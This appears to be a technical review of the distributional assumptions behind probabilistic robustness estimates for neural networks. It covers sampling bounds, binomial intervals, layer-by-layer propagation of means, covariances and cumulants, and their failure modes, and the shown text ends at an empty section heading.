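# Distributional Assumptions in Probabilistic Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks

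## What a failure probability for a neural network takes for granted

Probabilistic robustness analysis estimates how often a neural network will fail when its input varies at random. The variation might be sensor noise in a camera or random edits to the text a language model receives, and the estimate might be one wrong answer in a million. Safety engineers want these estimates to support arguments that a whole system is safe enough to run. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reviews this use and the main ways of computing the estimates.

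Analysts have to infer a failure probability of one in a million, either by running the network a limited number of times or by calculating with its weights. Both methods need assumptions about probability distributions. The calculation can be completed just as easily when an assumption is false, but the result can then be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more.

Most of the methods concern classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier's input is a list of numbers. For example, a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common activation function, the ReLU,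 replaces negative values with zero. A neuron's activation is its output for a given input.

The last layer yields one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_C$ into positive confidence scores that add up to one:

$$\text{confidence in class } i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \cdots + e^{z_C}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest logit. This formula does not guarantee that the network is right nine times in ten when its confidence score is 0.9, even though confidence scores look like probabilities.

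### Two kinds of robustness

Worst-case robustness is a yes-or-no property. A network $f$ has it at an input $x_0$, for disturbances up to size $\delta$, if

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x_0) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

A single exception anywhere within distance $\delta$ is enough to break it. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, objected that this is too strict where nobody is attacking the network, because some of the inputs within $\delta$ hardly ever occur. They proposed probabilistic robustness instead:

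$$\Pr_{x,x' \sim D}\big(\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le k\,\|x' - x\| \;\big|\; \|x' - x\| \le \delta\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

This means that, given that two inputs drawn at random from the input distribution $D$ lie within $\delta$ of each other, the network's outputs (here real numbers, such as confidence scores) differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. The definition involved an assumption from the start, because Mangal and colleagues expected that $D$ would usually be unknown and suggested using some standard distribution in its place.

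Most later work uses a simpler version that fixes one input and adds noise to it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, defined a margin $s(x)$, the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the class the network gave to the undisturbed input. The network fails when $s(x) \ge 0$, and the failure probability is

$$p = \Pr_{X \sim \text{input distribution}}\big(s(X) \ge 0\big).$$

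Probabilistic robustness at that input is then $1 - p$. (Who came first is a matter of taste. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, credit Mangal's group with the concept, while other authors trace the first formal definition to Webb's.)

A tiny $p$ is very weak evidence of worst-case robustness. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points. They then searched for errors by moving points along the sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's loss, and found them at a mean distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere,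 the closest two were 1.25 apart. A second, simpler network had an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$ and still had such errors. That estimate comes from treating a sum of 500 terms as Gaussian very far out in its tail, where the rare, extreme values lie, rather than from counting failures, so it also depends on a distributional assumption.

For a linear classifier the relation is exact. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and let $p$ be the resulting error rate. As Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, set out, the nearest error then lies at distance

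$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Their example has CIFAR-10 dimensions, $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%. A typical noise vector has length 5.54, and the nearest error is at 0.23. Lowering the error rate to one in a billion moves the nearest error only to 0.60, still about nine times closer than the typical noisy image. Real networks are not linear, but a theorem about Gaussian distributions gives the same expression as an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error, whatever the shape of the region where the network errs.

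Ordinary image classifiers show the same gap. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. After standard training, images that the network classified correctly stayed correct under uniform noise of size 0.03 with an average probability of 97.64%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of deliberate attacks, was 0%. Training on noisy images raised the average probability to 99.12% but left accuracy under AutoAttack at 0%.

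The first assumption behind any failure probability is that the disturbance is random and that nobody chooses it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that failing inputs may have probability zero under the input distribution and still exist for an attacker to use.

Even without an attacker, the analyst has to choose a distribution for the random noise. At a noise size of 0.12, the standard ResNet-18 in *PRBench* scores 47.07% under uniform noise, 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, consider it unrealistic to assume a known, fixed distribution, and instead take the lowest robustness over a set of distributions. If that set is unrestricted, it includes distributions that put all their weight on a single disturbance, and the result equals worst-case robustness. The gap between this lowest value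 and the robustness under one fixed distribution therefore depends on how wide a set the analyst allows, which is again a judgement about the world.

### Counting failures, and running out of samples

Once the input distribution is settled, the obvious way to estimate $p$ is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing $N$ random inputs from that distribution, running the network on each, and dividing the number of failures by $N$. This method works for any network and needs no theory of how it operates, but it estimates $p$ poorly when failures are rare.

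Suppose that $N$ independent samples produce no failure at all. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of that is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^N = 0.05$. Taking logarithms, and using $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

A thousand runs without a failure support an upper bound of 0.003 on the failure probability. A bound of one in a billion requires about three billion such runs. Measuring a rate that low, rather than bounding it, requires around 100 billion samples for a standard error of 10% of the true value.

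Webb and colleagues ran into this limit on a very small six-input network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Of the 500 properties they tested, 172 were known to be violable. Plain Monte Carlo with ten billion samples per property missed eight of them. On a larger image network with about two million parameters, five million samples took about an hour. At that rate, three billion samples would take 25 days for one image and one noise size. Hardware has improved since 2018, but networks have also grown.

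The same paper also uses multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The margin first passes a low threshold, then, among the inputs where it did, a higher one, and so on until it reaches zero. Nine steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of one in a billion. The method found violations of all 172 properties, and a typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. But it needs random samples from ever narrower sets of inputs, and the estimate is unbiased only if those samples are perfect, which in practice they are not.

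The more drastic option, which takes less computation, is to assume the shape of the margin's distribution. Suppose that in a thousand runs of the network, the margin averages six standard deviations below zero. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the failure probability is one in a billion, an estimate that would otherwise take three billion runs. But hardly any of the thousand runs will have landed more than three or four standard deviations from the mean, so they provide almost no information about the distribution at six. Under a heavier-tailed distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), the failure probability would be about 0.0003, nearly 300,000 times as high.

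When failures do turn up in the sample, the standard tool is the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. For $k$ failures in $N$ runs and a permitted error probability $\beta$, its ends are

$$p_{\text{low}} = B^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\beta}{2};\, k,\, N-k+1\right), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = B^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\beta}{2};\, k+1,\, N-k\right),$$

where $B^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the beta distribution. (For $k = 0$ the lower end is zero.) Two failures in 1,000 runs give a 95% interval from about 0.0002 to 0.0072. The textbook shortcut, which treats the failure count as normally distributed, would give −0.0008 to 0.0048, with an impossible lower end and an upper end that is too optimistic. The exact interval contains the true value with at least the stated probability for every $N$. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026), a work on simplified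 models of physical systems, relies on it for that reason, and arrives at about 3,000 clean samples for a bound of one in a thousand.

The interval is exact only if the outcomes are independent and identically distributed, as *CORE-RL* (2026) states when applying it to control policies trained by trial and error. An analyst can nearly meet this condition by generating the noise on a computer, but meeting it with recorded data is much harder. For example, 1,000 video frames made up of 100 scenes with ten near-identical frames each amount to only about 100 trials. If the network fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure probability is 3%, not 0.3%. The interval also doesn't help if the noise in use differs from the noise in the test.

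### Where the assumptions enter

An analyst can make assumptions in four places. The first is the input. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) assumes a fixed input plus noise whose distribution is known but can take any form, and *PROVEN* (2018) uses knowledge of the noise distribution to certify larger disturbances than a worst-case analysis can. The second is the neurons inside the network, which some methods treat as independent or Gaussian to track randomness from layer to layer. The third is the output scores. RoMA, for example, fits a normal curve to confidence scores. The fourth is the sampling, where the analyst assumes that the draws are independent and that the random number generator works correctly.

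A probabilistic robustness analysis produces either a sound bound or a statistical estimate. A sound bound always holds if the stated assumptions are true. For example, if a proof shows that the network does not fail on any input in a region, and that region holds 99.9% of the input distribution, then the failure probability is at most 0.001. An estimate with a 95% interval can miss the true value up to one time in twenty, even when every assumption is true.

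Many methods combine sound analysis with sampling. Mangal and colleagues' algorithm first computes a region certain to contain every failure, then samples within it to estimate how likely failures are, so its final number is an estimate. *BaB-prob* (2025) describes a verifier that is sound in theory, but its experiments save time by computing probabilities with Monte Carlo sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. That confidence covers only sampling error. The experiments also assume Gaussian noise, and if the real noise is different, a sound bound for Gaussian noise can be as wrong as an estimate.

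### Uncorrelated but not independent

The most common assumption is independence, which is easy to confuse with the weaker condition of being uncorrelated. Two quantities are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero, which means they have no linear relation on average. Independent quantities with finite variance are always uncorrelated. Uncorrelated quantities are also independent if they are jointly Gaussian, but not necessarily if each is only Gaussian on its own.

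Let $X$ be a standard normal variable, and let $Y$ be $X$ or $-X$ depending on the toss of a fair coin. Then $Y$ is also standard normal. The covariance is $\tfrac{1}{2}E(X^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}E(X^2) = 0$, so $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, even though $X$ determines everything about $Y$ except its sign.

Both variables exceed 3 when $X$ exceeds 3 and the coin shows heads. The probability that $X$ exceeds 3 is 0.00135, so the probability that both do is half that, or 0.00067. If the variables were independent, it would be 0.00135 squared, or 0.0000018, which is about 370 times smaller.

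Neurons add up their inputs, so the sum $X + Y$ matters as well. Its variance is 2 whether the variables are independent or only uncorrelated, so an analyst who tracks only means and variances will calculate the variance correctly. But the chance that the sum exceeds 6 is 0.00067 in the coin example, about sixty times higher than the 0.000011 given by a normal distribution with variance 2.

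## Passing means and variances through the layers as if neurons were independent

An analyst can carry a description of the noise through a network once, layer by layer, instead of running the network on millions of noisy inputs. The simplest useful description is a mean and a variance for each neuron. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, used this method in image networks to attach an uncertainty to each prediction without the many runs per image that sampling requires. The means and variances at the last layer also give a failure probability.

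Gast and Roth used assumed density filtering. They start by giving every pixel independent Gaussian noise of the same variance. After each layer, the method replaces the true distribution of the neurons with the closest member of a simple family chosen in advance, in this case independent Gaussians, one per neuron. The closest member is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For independent Gaussians, this is the one that gives every neuron the correct mean and variance. The next layer takes this replacement as its input, so any error in it carries over into later layers.

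### The two steps of a layer

A layer first forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then applies the ReLU. Let the previous outputs $z_j$ have means $\mu_j$ and variances $v_j$, and let the new neuron compute $y = \sum_j w_j z_j + b$. Its mean is $\sum_j w_j \mu_j + b$, whatever the distribution of the $z_j$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_j w_j^2 v_j + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j w_k\, \mathrm{Cov}(z_j, z_k).$$

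Gast and Roth keep the first sum and drop the second. This step relies on the assumption that the neurons are independent, although it would be enough for them to be uncorrelated. It does not use the assumption that they are Gaussian.

It does in the next one. If $y$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then the output of the ReLU has

$$\text{mean } m = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{variance} = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - m^2,$$

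where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its distribution function. For a $y$ of any other shape these formulas are generally wrong, even with the correct $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Independence doesn't matter here, because each neuron passes through the ReLU on its own. (The variance formula printed in Gast and Roth's paper has $\mu$ where $\mu^2$ belongs. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 it would give a variance of −0.99 instead of 0.96.)

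The first layer's weighted sums are exactly Gaussian if the input noise is Gaussian, and their computed variances are also exact. Errors begin in the second layer because the first-layer neurons all take the same pixels as input, so their outputs are correlated, and because a ReLU's output is not Gaussian.

At the end of the network, the analyst needs one more step to get a failure probability. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, sketch it for a correct class $a$ and a competing class $b$. If the two logits are jointly Gaussian, the chance that $b$ beats $a$ is

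$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_b - \mu_a}{\sqrt{v_a + v_b - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}}\right).$$

The covariance appears here as well, and the independent version sets it to zero.

### Two neurons that share an input

A network with a single input can show both errors. Let $x$ be standard normal, and let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The formulas above give the exact mean of each neuron, $1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.399$, and the exact variance, $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2\pi} = 0.341$. But the two neurons are never active together, so their product is always zero and their covariance is $0 - 0.399^2 = -0.159$.

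Suppose one neuron in the next layer computes $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $x$, and another computes $h_1 + h_2$, which equals $|x|$. The table compares the true values with two Gaussian approximations.

| | Variance of $h_1-h_2$ | Chance that $h_1-h_2$ exceeds 3 | Variance of $h_1+h_2$ | Chance that $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0.00135 | 0.36 | 0.0027 |
| Independent Gaussians | 0.68 | 0.00014 | 0.68 | 0.0038 |
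| Gaussian with the correct covariance | 1 | 0.00135 | 0.36 | 0.00013 |

Assuming independence gives the sum and the difference the same variance, because squaring the weights removes their signs. This variance is too small for the difference, so the computed probability of exceeding 3 is about a tenth of the true value. Including the covariance corrects this error completely, because $x$ is Gaussian.

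For the sum, restoring the covariance makes the tail estimate worse. Assuming independence nearly doubles the variance, which raises the estimate, while a Gaussian has a thinner upper tail than $|x|$, which lowers it. These errors partly cancel, leaving the estimate only 1.4 times too high. Correcting the variance leaves only the error in shape, and the estimate is then about twenty times too low. Testing the independent method on this probability alone would therefore wrongly suggest that it works quite well.

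Errors in the variance also cause errors in the means one layer later, because the mean after a ReLU depends on the variance before it. Applying another ReLU to $h_1 - h_2$ gives an output with a true mean of 0.399, but assuming independence gives 0.329.

### Small correlations in wide layers

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the number of covariances grows much faster than the number of variances. The variance of a sum over 1,000 neurons has 1,000 variance terms and 999,000 covariance terms. If all weights and variances are equal and every pair of neurons has the same correlation $r$, the true variance of a sum over $n$ neurons is $1 + (n-1)r$ times the variance computed under independence. For $n = 1{,}000$ and a correlation of only 0.01, the true variance is about 11 times larger. If the sum is Gaussian, a threshold calculated under independence to be six standard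 deviations above the mean, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded, is actually 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and is exceeded 3.5% of the time.

Kuang and Lin give the extreme case, a network that copies a standard normal input into $m$ hidden neurons and averages them. The average equals the input, so its variance is 1, but treating the neurons as independent gives $1/m$. The method therefore underestimates the variance by a factor of $m$, which grows without limit as the layer widens.

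These examples are especially hard for the independent method because all the weights have the same sign. When signs are mixed, many covariance terms cancel, and the method can be much more accurate. This cancellation is not guaranteed in a trained network, whose weights were learned from data in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

### What Gast and Roth measured

One of their tests used FlowNet, a network that estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames. On the version of the Sintel film dataset without added blur, the network with propagated variances had an average error of 4.39 pixels, compared with 4.58 for the ordinary network, but it ran at 38 frames per second instead of 106. A sampling method that averaged 30 runs per image ran at 3 frames per second. The propagated uncertainties also matched the errors better than the sampled ones, with an average log likelihood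 (higher is better) of −3.9 against −7.1.

On CIFAR-10, propagation combined with a new output layer raised accuracy from 90.62% to 91.51%. Gast and Roth also report greater robustness to deliberate attacks, but in their results the gain came from the output layer. Under the mildest attack they tried, accuracy was 46.66% for the ordinary network, 66.49% with the new output layer alone, 55.91% with both the new output layer and propagation, and only about 20% with propagation and a conventional softmax output.

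None of these tests compares the propagated variances with the variances that real input noise produces. The networks were also trained with the method in place, and Kuang and Lin point out that training can hide a faulty formula, since the weights adjust until the final output fits the data. When someone analyses a finished network, the weights are fixed and can't compensate for the error. A smaller problem is that Gast and Roth add 0.0001 to every variance in every layer for numerical reasons. This equals the variance of the input noise they assume, so their output variances describe more than the input noise.

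### Keeping the covariances

The obvious fix is to carry the full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer. The linear step with weight matrix $W$ turns $\Sigma$ into exactly $W \Sigma W^\top$. The ReLU step is harder because the analyst needs the covariance of two ReLU outputs whose inputs are correlated Gaussians.

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, found a series for it that works for many activation functions. If the inputs to neurons $i$ and $j$ have correlation $\rho$, their outputs $z_i$ and $z_j$ have covariance

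$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j) = \rho\, D_1(i)\,D_1(j) + \frac{\rho^2}{2!}\, D_2(i)\,D_2(j) + \frac{\rho^3}{3!}\, D_3(i)\,D_3(j) + \cdots$$

Here $D_k$ is the $k$-th derivative of a neuron's mean output with respect to its input mean $\mu$, multiplied by $\sigma^k$. For the ReLU, $D_1$ is $\sigma\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ and $D_2$ is $\sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)$. In the two-neuron example $\rho$ is −1, which is the hardest case for a series in powers of $\rho$. One term gives a covariance of −0.25, two terms give −0.170 and four give −0.164, while the true value is −0.159.

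At moderate correlations, the series converges quickly. With $\rho = 0.5$, unit variances and input means between −5 and 5, Wright and colleagues measured a largest error of 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. An earlier 2019 approximation by Wu and colleagues had a largest error of 0.116.

Kuang and Lin replaced the series with an exact formula for the ReLU, along with several other activation functions. Write $a_i = \mu_i/\sigma_i$. Let $\Phi_2$ be the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ both fall below given values, and $\phi_2$ their joint density. Then

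$$\begin{aligned} E[z_1 z_2] ={}& (\mu_1\mu_2 + \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2)\,\Phi_2(a_1,a_2;\rho) + \sigma_1\sigma_2(1-\rho^2)\,\phi_2(a_1,a_2;\rho) \\ &+ \mu_2\sigma_1\,\phi(a_1)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{a_2-\rho a_1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right) + \mu_1\sigma_2\,\phi(a_2)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{a_1-\rho a_2}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right), \end{aligned}$$

and subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance. In the two-neuron example all four terms vanish as $\rho$ approaches −1, which leaves $-0.399^2 = -0.159$, as it should. Computing $\Phi_2$ still takes a small numerical integral, which Kuang and Lin evaluate at ten points. Several papers on neural networks had assumed that no closed formula existed, although Kuang and Lin note that a 1990 statistics paper by Bengt Muthén offers another way to derive the ReLU case.

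### The cost, and a shortcut

Running a fully connected layer of $n$ neurons on one input takes about $n^2$ multiplications, while computing $W \Sigma W^\top$ takes about $n^3$. This is manageable for the networks of a few hundred neurons per layer that Kuang and Lin tested. Their method took 88 milliseconds on a network with five hidden layers of 400 neurons, while 65,536 samples took 1.79 seconds. Covariance matrices are much larger for image networks. The first layer of the small digit classifier that Wright and colleagues used has 28 × 28 × 32 = 25,088 outputs, so its covariance matrix has 629 million entries.

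Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, avoid storing this matrix. They approximate the covariance after the ReLU by $N \Sigma N$, where $N$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)$. If the input covariance is a product $QQ^\top$ and $Q$ has only a few columns, every later covariance has the same form, so the method only has to carry $Q$ forward. With the 30 columns they used, the layer above needs about 750,000 numbers instead of 629 million.

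The shortcut loses accuracy because $N \Sigma N$ is only the first term of the series above, applied to the variances as well as the covariances. In the two-neuron example it gives each neuron a variance of 0.25 and the pair a covariance of −0.25. The variance of $h_1 - h_2$ is then $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1$, which is correct. But the variance of $h_1 + h_2$ is $0.25 + 0.25 - 0.5 = 0$, so the shortcut treats $|x|$ as a constant and rules out values above 3. Given the correct covariances before the ReLU, the missing terms can only add to the variance of a weighted sum, so within a layer the shortcut never overestimates this variance. Underestimating it is usually the more dangerous error when estimating rare failures.

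Macdonald and colleagues wanted to find the pixels that matter most to a decision, so they kept some pixels fixed, randomised the rest and computed how much the score changed. This did not require accurate tails. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the variance-only and low-rank versions picked out similar regions. On the colour photographs of STL-10, with a much larger network, the differences were clearer, and the low-rank version captured finer details such as a dog's face. Macdonald and colleagues tested the maps against random samples, but did not test the variances.

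### Comparisons with sampling

Wright and colleagues tested the calculated variances on networks with random weights and four or eight layers, some fully connected with 100 neurons per layer and some convolutional. The input noise was Gaussian with random covariances. For each network, they divided the output variance from 75,000 samples by the calculated variance, so a ratio of 1 means the two agree, and repeated this 200 times. The average ratios were between 1.007 and 1.016. A 2018 method by Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem, which replaces the network with a simpler piecewise-linear approximation, had average ratios between 1.07 and 1.22, and its ratios varied far more.

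On a trained MNIST classifier the gap was larger. The average ratios for the ten logits were between 1.001 and 1.009 for the covariance series, and between 1.38 and 1.73 for the older method. The series results are very good for means and variances. All fourteen of its averages are slightly above 1, so the calculated variance was slightly too small on average. The experiments leave out the variance-only method and do not examine the tails, and 75,000 samples would have revealed little about events rarer than about one in 25,000.

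Kuang and Lin include a variance-only version of their method, which uses the same formulas but sets all covariances within a layer to zero. An early version of their paper gives full results for one case, a small trained network with an S-shaped activation function and very noisy input. The variance-only result had a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best possible Gaussian 28 times as large as the result with covariances. They report that the variance-only method gave too narrow an output distribution in many of the final set of 108 test cases, which had up to 20 hidden layers.

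Some tasks need covariances as well as variances. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) tracks the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable weather model, from noisy measurements of one variable. The tracker uses the covariance between the predicted state and the predicted measurement to set how far each new measurement moves its estimate. With that covariance set to zero, the measurements never changed the estimate. With covariances included, the method had a typical error of 9.76, compared with 12.5 for the next-best method.

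### What tracking covariances leaves unrepaired

The calculation still treats the inputs to every ReLU layer as jointly Gaussian. Wright and colleagues say the central limit theorem loosely justifies this, since sums of many weakly dependent terms tend towards a normal distribution, and they list a proper theory of when the assumption holds among the open questions. The theorem is weak support for estimates of failure probabilities, because the normal approximation needs far more terms to become accurate in the tails of a distribution than in the middle. It also doesn't justify the assumption when a few inputs drive many neurons at once, as in the $|x|$ example.

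The early test case from Kuang and Lin shows how much of the error is due to shape. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The variance-only result was 0.310 from the sampled distribution, and the result with covariances was 0.111. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance was still 0.095 away, so better covariances could have reduced the error only slightly. Reducing it further requires higher-order corrections for the shape.

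The error can also make the method report failures that never happen. In another of Kuang and Lin's examples, a hidden neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron switches on only if that output exceeds 3, so the true failure rate is zero. The method would report a failure rate of 2.3%, because a Gaussian with the correct mean of 1 and variance of 1 exceeds 3 with that probability.

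Kuang and Lin prove that when the noise is small, shrinking it tenfold reduces their method's error by a factor of 10,000, compared with 100 for the common approach of treating the network as linear around the undisturbed input. The proof requires activation functions with four bounded derivatives, which the ReLU lacks. It also bounds the error only for averages of smooth functions of the output, so it does not cover a failure probability, which is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1.

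Kuang and Lin cite a 2025 result by Feischl and Zehetgruber that computing the exact average output of a general deep network over its inputs is #P-hard in the number of inputs, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. A ReLU network can encode a formula by outputting 1 for inputs that satisfy it and 0 for the rest, so its average output over random inputs is the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula. Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time method that passes Gaussians from layer to layer must therefore be inexact for some networks. The result concerns exact answers in the worst case, so it does not rule out good approximations on particular networks.

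Covariance tracking also assumes that the input noise is Gaussian with a known covariance. This allows correlated pixels, which Gast and Roth's version does not, but a covariance matrix cannot describe every kind of dependence between inputs. The exact formulas do not yet extend to softmax inside a network, so they cannot handle the attention layers of language models. Kuang and Lin leave that extension as an open problem.

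## Correcting the Gaussian approximation in wide random networks

Covariance tracking corrects the variances but still assumes a Gaussian shape. To correct the shape, a method must also carry from layer to layer some numbers that describe how the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The most developed method of this kind comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tries to predict the behaviour of AI systems from their weights.

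### Independence as a starting guess

Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the underlying idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If nobody has specific information about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, the default estimate is

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y].$$

If someone points out a dependence between $X$ and $Y$, we revise this estimate to $E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$. Gast and Roth's variance-only method presumes that every pair of neurons is independent and never makes this correction.

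Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that would revise its estimates in response to good arguments but not spurious ones, such as an argument that points out only the dependences that raise an estimate. They listed properties that such a procedure should have, found that no existing candidate has them all, and left open whether any procedure could.

Presuming independence can save a lot of computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophic output that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the output has probability $10^{-18}$, and estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million runs. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ runs. In the example, someone has established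 the independence by studying the network. If it were only a guess and the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

### Cumulants

Covariance describes dependence between two quantities. Cumulants extend it to any number of them. The first-order cumulant $\kappa(X)$ is the mean, the second-order cumulant $\kappa(X,Y)$ is the covariance, and the third is

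$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = E\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big].$$

From the fourth order on, the average of the product also contains contributions from pairs, which the definition removes. For quantities with mean zero,

$$\kappa(X,Y,Z,W) = E[XYZW] - E[XY]E[ZW] - E[XZ]E[YW] - E[XW]E[YZ].$$

The same quantity can appear more than once in a cumulant. $\kappa(X,X)$ is the variance of $X$, $\kappa(X,X,X)$ measures how lopsided its distribution is, and a positive $\kappa(X,X,X,X)$ usually means heavier tails than a Gaussian's.

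A Gaussian has no cumulants beyond the second. The cumulants of a single quantity, written $\kappa_1, \kappa_2, \ldots$ for short, are the coefficients in the series

$$\ln E\big[e^{tX}\big] = \kappa_1 t + \kappa_2 \frac{t^2}{2!} + \kappa_3 \frac{t^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

The cumulant generating function of a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is exactly $\mu t + \sigma^2 t^2/2$. It has no terms beyond $t^2$, so $\kappa_3$, $\kappa_4$ and all higher cumulants are zero. Joint cumulants above second order are also zero for jointly Gaussian quantities. Treating a layer as jointly Gaussian therefore sets all these cumulants to zero.

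A cumulant is also zero if the quantities in it fall into two groups that are independent of each other. An analyst who drops the third-order cumulants therefore makes a presumption of independence at third order, accepting the dependence between pairs but presuming that triples add no further dependence.

In the $|x|$ example, the third cumulant is 0.218. Adding the first correction term of an Edgeworth series, which accounts for this cumulant, raises the estimated chance that $|x|$ exceeds 3 from 0.00013 to 0.0012. The true value is 0.0027, so including the third cumulant reduces the error from a factor of twenty to about 2.3.

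### Carrying cumulants through a layer

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this idea to fully connected networks with $n$ neurons in every layer. The weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance $2/n$, a common starting point for training, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Given the weights of one network, the algorithm estimates the average of each output over all inputs without running the network on any of them. This average can express a failure probability if the last activation function is replaced with one that outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it.

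The algorithm, cumulant propagation, first fixes a maximum order $K$. At the input layer, every input has variance 1 and all other cumulants are zero. The algorithm then applies the same two steps as before to each layer.

The weighted sums cause no error. If $y = Wx$, then

$$\kappa(y_a, y_b, y_c) = \sum_{i,j,k} W_{ai} W_{bj} W_{ck}\, \kappa(x_i, x_j, x_k),$$

and similarly for other orders. For second-order cumulants this is the familiar $W \Sigma W^\top$.

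The activation function needs an approximation. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, which are convenient for averages over a Gaussian. The coefficients are the same derivatives that appear in the covariance series of Wright and colleagues. Each output cumulant is then a sum of products of these coefficients and the input cumulants, and the covariance series is the special case in which all input cumulants beyond the second are zero. For the mean of a ReLU whose input $z$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the first two corrections are

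$$E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] \approx \text{Gaussian formula} - \frac{\kappa_3\,\mu}{6\sigma^3}\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \frac{\kappa_4\,(\mu^2-\sigma^2)}{24\sigma^5}\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

After the last layer, the estimated first-order cumulants are the answer.

Storage grows quickly with $K$. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants and 16.8 million third-order ones, counting each ordering of the indices separately. Wu and colleagues found that the highest-order cumulants can be written in a factorized form with $n^{K-1}$ numbers instead of $n^K$. Every step of the algorithm preserves this form, and using it makes the algorithm faster by a factor of about $n$ without changing the result.

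### Neurons that appear twice

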